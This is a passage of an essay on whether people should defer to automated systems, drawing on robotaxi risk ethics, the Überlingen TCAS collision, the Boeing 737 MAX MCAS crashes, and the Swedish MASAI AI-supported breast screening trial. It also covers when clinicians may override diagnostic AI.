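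Philosophers disagree about whether identified lives deserve priority. *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), a collection edited by Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, discusses the argument that a trapped miner has a stronger claim than a thousand people who each face a tiny risk, because the danger is concentrated on him. Even if that argument holds for miners, it can't justify halting a robotaxi programme. Stopping Uber's tests after Herzberg's death could only protect future pedestrians, who were as anonymous as the people automated cars might one day save.

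### Fewer deaths, but different ones

Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some city, and machines would kill 40. Of those 40 people, 25 would have died anyway and 15 would have lived. Switching to machines would therefore save 75 people and kill 15 others, for a net gain of 60 lives.

Consequentialists would make the change unless it did serious harm in some other way, since 40 deaths are better than 100. Foot's view is harder to apply. She says nobody may knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes to manufacture something that will save many, even if the poisoning is only a side effect. The 15 seem to be in the same position as the person who breathes the fumes.

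But the city already has the equivalent of a factory whose fumes kill 100 people a year. A taxi company that replaces its drivers with machines is choosing between killing more people and killing fewer, like the driver of a runaway trolley who can only choose which track to take. Foot thought the driver should steer towards one person instead of five, because he kills somebody either way. A new company that has never killed anyone can't use this defence, even if its cars would save the same 75 people and kill the same 15. It is hard to believe that identical cars could be permissible for one owner and not for another. Stafforini, in *doing and allowing*, quotes a similar doubt from McMahan, who asks whether the way a person acts on one occasion could really matter more than all the life that someone else will lose.

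The figure of 15 may also be too low. A crash depends on where each car is at a particular second, and replacing the drivers would change that across the whole city, so nearly all of the 40 might be people who would otherwise have lived. But even retiming the traffic lights would change who dies, and nobody thinks a city wrongs those people by doing it. This suggests that what matters is the risk the city imposes on each person, not whether the victims are the same people as before.

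Contractualists follow T. M. Scanlon in holding that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to each person it affects, and they compare individuals' objections one at a time instead of adding them up. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), judges those objections by each person's prospects before the act. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if all get the second vaccine, but Frick favours it because it gives every child better prospects.

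If the city has a million people who all face the same risk, the machines cut each person's chance of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000. Nobody has an objection beforehand, including the 15.

The answer changes if the new risk falls on one group. Suppose 50,000 of the residents are cyclists, 5 of them die each year under human drivers, and all 15 new victims are cyclists. If the machines save none of the original 5, a cyclist's risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,500, an increase of 3 in 10,000. Everyone else's risk falls by only about 0.8 in 10,000. A cyclist then has the strongest individual objection, so a strict version of Frick's view would rule out the machines even though they save 60 lives a year overall. Waymo's results show no such pattern for pedestrians, who were in 93% fewer injury crashes according to de Rugy, but an average for all road users could hide one.

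Other contractualists judge by the outcome. They give each of the 15 a full-strength objection to the change, because somebody will certainly die from it even if nobody knows who. Each of the 75 has an equally strong objection to keeping human drivers. Scanlon lets numbers break a tie between equal objections, so with 75 objections against 15, the machines are the better choice. But if people have a stronger objection to being killed than to not being saved, the 15 objections prevail, because these contractualists won't add up 75 weaker objections to outweigh a stronger one.

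That last view would rule out too much. Airbags have saved tens of thousands of Americans, but NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Many of the victims were children. Few people think regulators should have banned airbags, though the children's parents had a strong complaint about how the early ones worked. Carmakers made airbags inflate less forcefully, and safety officials told parents to put children in the back seat. If robotaxis endangered cyclists, a city could likewise keep the cars off certain streets until the company fixed the problem.

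### Whether the distinction is only a bias

Some psychologists suspect that people are making a mistake when they hesitate to replace one set of deaths with a smaller one. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but would itself kill some. They then asked for the highest vaccine death rate people would accept for their own child. Anyone who only wanted the child to live should have accepted up to 9 in 10,000. Many gave a much lower figure, and the reluctant ones accepted about 5 on average. People showed the same reluctance when they imagined setting policy for many children. Ritov and Baron call this omission bias, the tendency to prefer a harmful omission to a less harmful act.

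People became even more reluctant when they heard that the vaccine killed only children in a particular risk group, although its overall death rate was the same and no test could identify those children. This resembles the worry about the 15 replaced victims, whom nobody can identify beforehand either. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued in 2003 that problems with the original questions had made the bias look more common than it is.

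Even if the bias is common, it doesn't debunk Foot's distinction. In the vaccine experiment, the same child faces both risks, so a parent who refuses the vaccine protects nobody's rights and leaves the child in more danger. Foot's examples, by contrast, involve harming one person to benefit others. Ritov and Baron themselves describe the reluctance as an overgeneralization, in which people apply a distinction where it is irrelevant, so the distinction may be relevant elsewhere. Still, the experiment gives people a reason to distrust their intuitions about robotaxis, which may come from the same habit.

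A robotaxi that lowers everyone's risk is like the vaccine, and a legislator who rejects it because it will sometimes kill is making the parents' mistake. But if it lowers passengers' risk by raising cyclists' risk, the cyclists have a complaint that can't be dismissed as omission bias. A regulator could tell these cases apart by requiring companies to report injuries separately for each kind of road user.

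## The aviation rule that pilots must obey a collision-avoidance computer

More than twenty years ago, aviation handed one emergency decision to computers. When two airliners are about to collide, a computer in each cockpit chooses whether its crew should climb or descend. International rules require the pilots to obey, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite. This is a much smaller handover than a city's switch to robotaxis, which would give machines every driving decision.

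### How TCAS II works

The computer is part of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. The version that issues commands, TCAS II, applies rules that engineers wrote in advance and does not use machine learning. It still raises the question of whether people should have to follow a machine that decides better than they do.

According to an introduction to the system by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, TCAS II sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft. From their replies it tracks each aircraft's distance, direction and altitude, and estimates how soon the two will be closest:

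time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed.

For example, two aircraft that are 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots will be at their closest in 36 seconds. First, a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory commands them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS II, the computers exchange data so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

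The developers ran millions of computer simulations. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled flights, with the display hidden from the pilots so that observers could judge its commands before anyone acted on them. In a second trial in 1987, the pilots could see and follow the commands. Safety studies found that TCAS II would cut near-collisions by more than 90% but would also cause a few. Regulators accepted that trade, which resembles cutting road deaths from 100 to 40 when some of the 40 people killed would otherwise have lived.

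### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter carrying two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, on paths that crossed at right angles. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the next few minutes in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years, and he was working at two screens while guiding in a delayed Airbus. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision warning and his direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't get through to him.

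Both crews received a traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Just as he finished speaking, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing, which was about 50 feet lower, to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out the "climb" command. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller, and the crew kept descending.

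The controller repeated his instruction and turned his attention back to the Airbus. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board.

### Why partial obedience is dangerous

It is tempting to conclude that the computer was right and the controller was wrong. Specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, did find in simulations that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS. But the controller's instruction would probably have prevented the collision too if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev was over 1,000 feet lower by the time their paths crossed. The aircraft collided because each crew followed a different plan:

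| | Boeing descends (TCAS command) | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs (TCAS command) | Safe separation | Several hundred feet apart |
| Tupolev stays level | Several hundred feet apart | Collision |
| Tupolev descends (controller's instruction) | Collision | About 1,000 feet apart |

The distances are rough estimates from the aircraft's rates of climb and descent. Climbing was the only choice that kept the Tupolev safe whatever the Boeing did. Descending was safe only if the Boeing's crew ignored their own computer, and the Tupolev's crew had no reason to expect that.

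This gives pilots a reason to obey that doesn't depend on the computer having better judgment in each case. If every crew trusted its own judgment and independently did the opposite of the command in one encounter in ten, exactly one of the two crews would disobey in 18% of encounters (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Even pilots with excellent judgment would endanger each other, because neither crew would know what the other had decided. A radiologist who overrides an AI may be wrong about her own patient, but she doesn't make it dangerous for another radiologist to follow the AI.

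The need to coordinate explains why everyone should obey the same authority, but not why that authority should be the computer. One reason to choose the computer is that the controller had less information. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and he could learn of a TCAS command only if a pilot reported it by radio. The Boeing's crew reported theirs after 23 seconds, as soon as the frequency was free, but he didn't hear them. A second reason is that TCAS issues a command only when the normal means of keeping aircraft apart have failed or are about to, so it needs to be better than controllers only in those encounters.

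The pilots couldn't see enough to do better either. The Tupolev's commander spotted the Boeing almost a minute before the collision, but he couldn't judge its altitude at night with nothing to compare it with. When TCAS issued the command to climb, the Boeing looked about as wide as a pinhead at arm's length.

Lange's account of deference to AI would let users decline to defer when a comparably reliable authority disagrees with the machine. The Tupolev's captain was in that position, and the BFU accepts that his decision looked correct from his point of view. The exception may be sensible for someone deciding alone, but it is dangerous when another person is relying on them to follow the machine's advice.

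### What the rules require now

The rules in force in 2002 did not state this duty clearly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards, told pilots that nothing in its TCAS procedures prevented them from "exercising their best judgement and full authority". Its warning against manoeuvring opposite to a command appeared in an annex devoted mainly to technical specifications. The Tupolev's manual prohibited such manoeuvres but also described keeping a lookout and following the controller's instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision. The crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator.

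The BFU concluded that the only procedure TCAS allows is to comply without delay. Three months after the accident, it recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS regardless of what a controller said. ICAO revised its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now respond to a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

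Pilots may still refuse a TCAS command if complying would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take priority over TCAS, since a descent to avoid another aircraft could fly the plane into a mountain. Seeing the other aircraft is a more doubtful reason to refuse. FAA guidance from 2001 let a crew disregard a command if they had definitely identified the aircraft that caused it and could keep clear, but ICAO's procedures warn that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the command.

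The duty also affects who is responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Once an aircraft leaves its assigned path to obey TCAS, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. Flight Safety Foundation quotes FAA guidance that a crew who don't respond to a TCAS command take on that responsibility themselves.

### How well pilots comply

Pilots do not always do what the rules require. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, looked at how pilots around Boston responded to the system's commands to climb. Only 13% reacted as quickly and strongly as its designers had assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction. Some of that last group had probably seen the other aircraft and decided that they didn't need to climb. Still, if real pilots behave like this, the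 system will protect people less well than it does in simulations where pilots obey.

Some pilots disobeyed TCAS by accident. The instruction "adjust vertical speed" always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but European monitoring found many cases in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the revised software. The new version replaced the phrase with "level off", which is much harder to misunderstand.

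Engineers also changed the system to cope better when a crew disobeys. The version in use at Überlingen could reverse its commands, but only when the aircraft told to descend was more than 100 feet above the other. The designers had set this condition because frequent reversals would have made pilots trust the system less. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended too close together in altitude to meet it. Eurocontrol had developed a software change before the accident, and later found that it would have reversed the commands and separated the aircraft, provided the Boeing's crew had obeyed the reversed command too.

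MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes how its staff and the FAA's technical centre evaluated a revised change to the collision-avoidance system, proposed in 2004. According to FAA slides, Europe did not require the new version on all airliners covered by its rules until December 2015. For more than 13 years after the collision, pilots therefore had a duty to obey a system with a known weakness. Obeying was still safer than disobeying, but people who are required to follow a machine depend on others to repair it.

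Some newer Airbus aircraft can also fly the commands on autopilot, which removes the delay while a pilot reacts.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are the obvious counterexamples to trusting cockpit software. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which Boeing had added to make the plane handle like earlier 737s. If a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the airflow, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

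The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and on both flights that one gave false readings. When the pilots brought the nose back up, the software pushed it down again, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

MCAS moved the tail itself rather than telling the pilots what to do. Boeing counted on pilots to recognize a malfunction and counteract it within seconds, although it had left MCAS out of their manuals. The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but couldn't turn the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

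People died at Überlingen because a crew disobeyed the collision-avoidance computer. But an earlier Lion Air crew survived a fault in MCAS because they could switch it off, and a rule that pilots must always leave it running would have made that fault even more dangerous.

### Whether anyone could have told the cases apart

Several reasons for requiring pilots to obey TCAS also applied on the 737 MAX. Pilots had only seconds to act, and everyone agreed that the aim was to avoid a crash. Like the automated system on the 737 MAX, TCAS also depends on outside data, and it can issue a bad command if the other aircraft reports the wrong altitude.

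However, a false alarm from MCAS was far more dangerous than one from TCAS. If TCAS commands an unnecessary climb, the aircraft usually ends up a few hundred feet from its assigned altitude, which is seldom dangerous. MCAS could destroy an aircraft by repeatedly pushing the nose down near the ground when there was no need. MCAS also did not coordinate one aircraft with another, so no other crew depended on a pilot leaving it on.

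TCAS and MCAS were also tested differently. Observers watched TCAS on ordinary flights before pilots could act on it, and airlines then tried it for thousands of hours more. Before the crashes, Boeing had not used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to a false sensor reading and all the warnings it would trigger. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at one time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

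Boeing could have recognized these dangers before the first crash. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had considered the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead the software. Most airline pilots could not have raised the question because they had never heard of MCAS. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash followed.

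TCAS had shown warning signs too. In 2001, the year before Überlingen, two airliners nearly collided over Japan when one crew manoeuvred against a TCAS command. Foreseeable faults therefore don't distinguish a machine that people should obey from one they shouldn't. A more useful test is what would happen if the machine acted on false information and the pilots did nothing to stop it. Simulations could have shown this for both systems before either carried passengers. The results would have supported a duty to follow TCAS, as long as the exceptions for stalls and terrain remained, and ruled out a similar duty for MCAS.

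The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time they show the nose too high, and can't move the tail farther than pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

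## Whether clinicians must use AI that reads scans better

A doctor could have a duty to use an AI and still be free to disagree with it, unlike a pilot, who must obey the collision-avoidance computer. The strongest evidence for a duty to use AI comes from breast screening in Sweden, where researchers compared radiologists working with and without an AI's help.

### The Swedish trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In a trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four Swedish sites either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. A commercial program called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025). One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, about nine in ten,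 and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were told to read the scan before turning the marks on.

The final results came from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, after two more years of follow-up:

| | With AI | Without AI |
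|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers, had 7 more false alarms, and did 44% fewer readings. The detection rate was 29% higher (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

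In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every scan, and radiologists made every decision to call a woman back. The trial therefore compared radiologists alone with radiologists using AI, which is the right comparison for a duty to use AI. It provides no error rate for the AI by itself, so it can't support a duty to follow the AI's judgment or a plan to do without radiologists. Radiologists did hand over one decision to the AI, whose score determined whether a second radiologist would read the scan.

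### Cancers that appeared between screenings

Some breast tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery. MASAI's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next screening. These are often more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds.

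The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI support as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so AI support narrowly met that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) wrongly reports the 12% as an established reduction, since a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

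Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. A cancer counted as missed only if it appeared before the next screening. In total, doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the group without AI, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours. The next round of screening would probably have found many of the missing 65 in the group without AI. Some of the difference may reflect chance or overdiagnosis, and overdiagnosis makes a screening method look more sensitive than it is. Reassuringly, the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early tumours, which are the most likely to be harmless.

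Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that no analysis of MASAI measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial is good evidence that AI support finds cancers earlier, but not direct evidence that it saves lives. That is still a reasonable inference, because doctors attribute much of the benefit of mammography to early treatment.

Results from other studies are mostly consistent with MASAI's. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites two non-randomized studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. Sánchez reviews a randomized colonoscopy trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors detected a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) is the registry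 entry for EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening with a planned enrollment of 660,000 women. The trial had not begun recruiting when it was registered.

### Who owes the duty

A doctor has a stronger reason to use such a system than Singer's passer-by has to save the drowning child. She has accepted responsibility for the patient, who relies on her to take reasonable precautions. If the AI is already running and helps her find more cancers with almost no additional false alarms, ignoring it puts her patients at risk for very little benefit. She can't easily claim that she merely allowed the cancer to grow. According to Berz, English law would not treat a failure to use a diagnostic tool as an omission, because the tool is part of the care the doctor is already giving.

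But the duty to adopt a system like the Swedish one falls mainly on the screening programme, because the software works inside the hospitals' image archive and sorts scans before any radiologist reads them.

Programmes have some excuses for delay. Berz notes that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI, 20 of them required by law. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, thinks it is fairly easy to get started, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* quotes her saying that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI. Where two radiologists now read every scan and radiologists are scarce, 44% fewer readings should make the cost easier to justify. A programme where only one radiologist reads each scan wouldn't save readings this way.

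Patients may also object. Of the 106,106 women screened during MASAI, 172 (about 1 in 600) declined to take part. Women were included unless they opted out, so the low number doesn't prove that the rest were enthusiastic. It does suggest that a programme could give the few who object a reading without AI with little extra work.

### How the legal standard changes

English courts have judged doctors by professional custom since *Bolam* (1957). A doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. This rule protects her from a judge who knows less medicine, but it could also protect a whole profession that refuses to modernize. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that the accepted practice must also have a logical basis, so a claimant can argue that new research or technology has made the custom indefensible.

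Berz argues that a trial like MASAI doesn't immediately make reading without AI illogical, partly because doctors often can't tell how a system's published accuracy applies to their own patients. They know little about the data it was trained on, and she thinks regulators' approval of an AI device offers much less assurance than approval of a drug. Approval is still necessary, and a doctor who used an unapproved program because she had read that it was more accurate would risk being found negligent.

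Berz also argues that an AI that beats the average doctor may not beat the particular doctor being sued. Radiologists do vary widely in ability. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, mentions a commercial system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists, so the other 39% did at least as well. But this argument fits poorly with Berz's own account of negligence law, which holds doctors to a common standard so that courts don't have to assess each one's ability. It is also less persuasive against a duty to use AI than against replacing doctors with it. A radiologist who reads scans better than the AI may still do better with its help than alone, and most of the radiologists in MASAI were very experienced.

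Besides good statistics, Berz requires endorsement by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the NHS, and disclosure of the system's purpose, training data and weaknesses. The endorsing body assesses whether the system works well enough across different settings to be worth its cost, which a doctor can't do alone.

After that, a doctor who doesn't use the system has to explain why. Good explanations would be that the system was unavailable, the patient differed from those it was designed for, or the patient refused it after hearing the facts. General unease would not be enough. If most doctors come to rely on the system, using it becomes the custom, and *Bolam* then favours those who use it. Froomkin and colleagues expected superior accuracy to create a duty to use such systems, and this process would create the same duty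 more slowly.

The legal duty will therefore tend to arise later than the moral one. If NICE took three years to evaluate a system that worked, the delay would harm patients even though no radiologist had been negligent.

### Whether doctors may prefer a system they understand

Transpara is a neural network, and nobody can fully trace how such a network produces a score. Some doctors would rather have a simpler system whose workings they can check, even if it is less accurate. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something in exchange. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain it.

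Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors respond to it well. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when following it would lead to better results. They are more likely to do this if they can't see how the algorithm works. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss 100 cancers, of which an opaque system detects 60 and an explainable one detects 50. She finds 30 more cancers if she accepts half of the opaque system's correct warnings, but 35 more if she accepts 70% of the explainable system's.

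Sparrow and Howard also call human drivers drunk robots in another paper. The two positions are consistent because a driverless car acts on its own output, whether or not a passenger would have trusted it, while a diagnostic system that only advises can't help a patient whose doctor ignores the advice.

A trial in Sanchez's review shows how large this gap can be. Doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Opacity can't be the whole explanation, because a language model will readily give reasons for its answers, although those reasons may not reflect how it reached them. Hatherley and colleagues have a similar worry about programs that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a diagnosis. The highlighting gives a doctor who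 disagrees little reason to change her mind.

Both sides' arguments imply that a system should be judged by how patients fare when doctors use it. Doctors came to trust aspirin because it worked in patients, and MASAI tested an opaque AI with the people who would use it. Once a trial like that has succeeded, a hospital can't refuse the system just because nobody can explain it. Without such a trial, London's case for the more accurate system is much weaker, since accuracy on stored images may not improve care. Hatherley and colleagues add that hospitals may not have to choose between accuracy and explainability, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that explainable models can often match opaque ones.

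### Hospitals unlike the test site

The better results in MASAI came from one Swedish region, with one maker's mammography machines, one AI program and mostly experienced radiologists. The researchers didn't record race or ethnicity, so they couldn't check whether the AI worked equally well for everyone. Berz thinks that if a hospital knows a system performs worse for a certain group, doctors may have to tell patients in that group before using it.

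*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of a Google system at new sites. On 115,973 stored mammograms from five NHS services, the AI alone detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. It raised slightly more false alarms, and the researchers saw no systematic differences between demographic groups. They then ran it on new scans at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the score at which the AI would flag a woman. Without recalibration, a hospital using the system could have called back too many women or too few.

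Some systems do much worse in a new setting. Sánchez cites an independent test of a program that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who wouldn't, the program ranked the first as higher-risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Software also changes after a trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The old version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the new one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, only scans with the top score get a second radiologist, so the update would send more of these cancers to two readers. The two versions did about equally well on interval cancers. This update seems to be an improvement,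 but a hospital can't assume the next one will be. The hospital would have to keep checking its results with the AI, and a duty to use it should lapse if those results became worse than those of double reading.

### When the alternative is a long wait or no doctor

MASAI compared AI support with reading by two radiologists, a high standard. Many patients have no specialist to read their scans, and a system could be worth using for them even if it is less accurate than a specialist.

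Sánchez describes a trial, in 900 people with diabetes, of an AI that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, without a specialist checking the images. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Suppose eye specialists would detect 95% of cases, but only 60% of people with diabetes in some district see one. Specialists would then find 57% of all cases (0.95 × 0.60), while the AI would find about 87% if every patient's local clinic had it.

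The AI would also make better use of the specialist's time. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would refer about 87 of them and 84 healthy people, so the specialist could see those 171 patients instead of trying to examine all 1,000. But the 13 patients with the disease that it missed might be falsely reassured, and finding the disease would do little good where nobody could treat it.

In 2025, Korom and colleagues at OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, studied an AI tool that assists clinicians in general practice. The tool, AI Consult, used the language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' decisions during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. Clinicians could ignore the warnings. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic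 errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Their patients were not significantly more likely to say they felt better. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, was helping to evaluate its own product.

Even so, the study compared the care a patient in Nairobi would get with and without the tool, which is the comparison that matters to her. It doesn't matter to her whether GPT-4o could match the best specialist in London. If the reduction in errors is real and the tool is affordable, Penda has a strong reason to provide it, even though a hospital with specialists on every ward might not.

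The places that a weaker system could help the most often have the least evidence about it. Sánchez searched in Spanish and Portuguese as well as English and found no eligible study from Latin America, where hospitals usually import such tools without testing them locally. A clinic there can't rely on Swedish results and may not be able to afford its own trial. It could start by running the system on new patients without acting on the output, then comparing that output with what doctors later found, as Google's researchers did in Britain. A health ministry could pay for this more easily than a clinic and would have more reason to, since the results would help every clinic with similar patients.

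## Whether clinicians must follow the AI when they disagree with it

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) open *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* with a doctor who thinks a patient's CT scan looks normal, although an AI system has marked an abnormality. They ask how the doctor should respond. She has already used the AI, so a duty to use it doesn't settle the question. A duty to follow it would require her to treat the scan as abnormal even though she believes it is normal.

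Nobody else is relying on this doctor to follow the machine, as other pilots rely on a pilot to obey TCAS. A duty to follow the AI would therefore have to rest on the AI being right more often than she is when the two disagree, which is a narrower claim than that it is right more often overall.

### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists studied a version of this problem long before modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions by clinicians, who weigh the facts about a person in their heads, with predictions made by putting such facts into a fixed statistical formula. He reviewed about twenty studies, on outcomes such as success in training and reoffending after parole. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

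Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that formulas had almost always matched or beaten clinicians in nearly 100 comparisons. In one, clinicians used a personality test to tell psychosis from neurosis in 861 patients. They were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them 67%. A formula that added three of the test's scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. When clinicians could see the formula's answer and choose whether to accept it, they improved but still didn't match it.

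In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies, Grove and colleagues found that formulas had a modest advantage over clinicians, with about 10% higher accuracy on average. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65.

Meehl also gave the best-known reason to override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The broken leg is easy to verify and almost decisive, but too rare for the formula to include. A radiologist might similarly know that the mark on a scan is a scar from an operation the software has no record of. Dawes and his co-authors accepted such exceptions, but warned that clinicians see too many of them. When clinicians were free to depart from a formula, they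 made more bad exceptions than good ones.

### How often an override must be right

Suppose an AI is right about 90% of scans, a doctor overrides it on 10%, and every scan is either normal or abnormal. Out of 1,000 scans, the AI gets 100 wrong and the doctor overrides 100. A correct override fixes one of the AI's errors, and a mistaken one creates a new error. If r is the share of overrides that are right, the final accuracy is

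0.90 + 0.10(2r − 1).

| Overrides that are right | AI errors fixed | New errors | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 90 | 82% |
| 30% | 30 | 70 | 86% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 90% |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 94% |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 98% |

The doctor improves on the AI only if more than half of her overrides are right. If she chose scans to override at random, she would be right only 10% of the time, because the AI is wrong on 10% of scans. If she overrides it on 100 of 1,000 scans, she has to catch 50 of its 100 errors to break even, since the other 50 overrides would replace correct answers with wrong ones.

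The more accurate the AI is, the fewer errors a clinician can correct. If she overrides it more than twice as often as it is wrong, she lowers accuracy even if she catches every error, because she overturns even more correct answers. That limit is 20% of scans for an AI that is 90% accurate and 2% for one that is 99% accurate.

The requirement of one half assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. For the patient with the CT scan they probably aren't, since a false alarm may lead only to another scan, while a missed tumour could be fatal. Suppose, for illustration, that a miss is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. The doctor should then order the follow-up whenever the chance of a tumour is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. To justify dismissing the AI's alarms, she would have to be right about them more than 95% of the time. When the AI calls a scan normal and she suspects a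 tumour, she needs to be right only about 5% of the time to justify a follow-up. A doctor can therefore think an alarm is probably false and still have a duty to act on it. The ratio would be much lower if the follow-up meant surgery.

### What happens when doctors can overrule the AI

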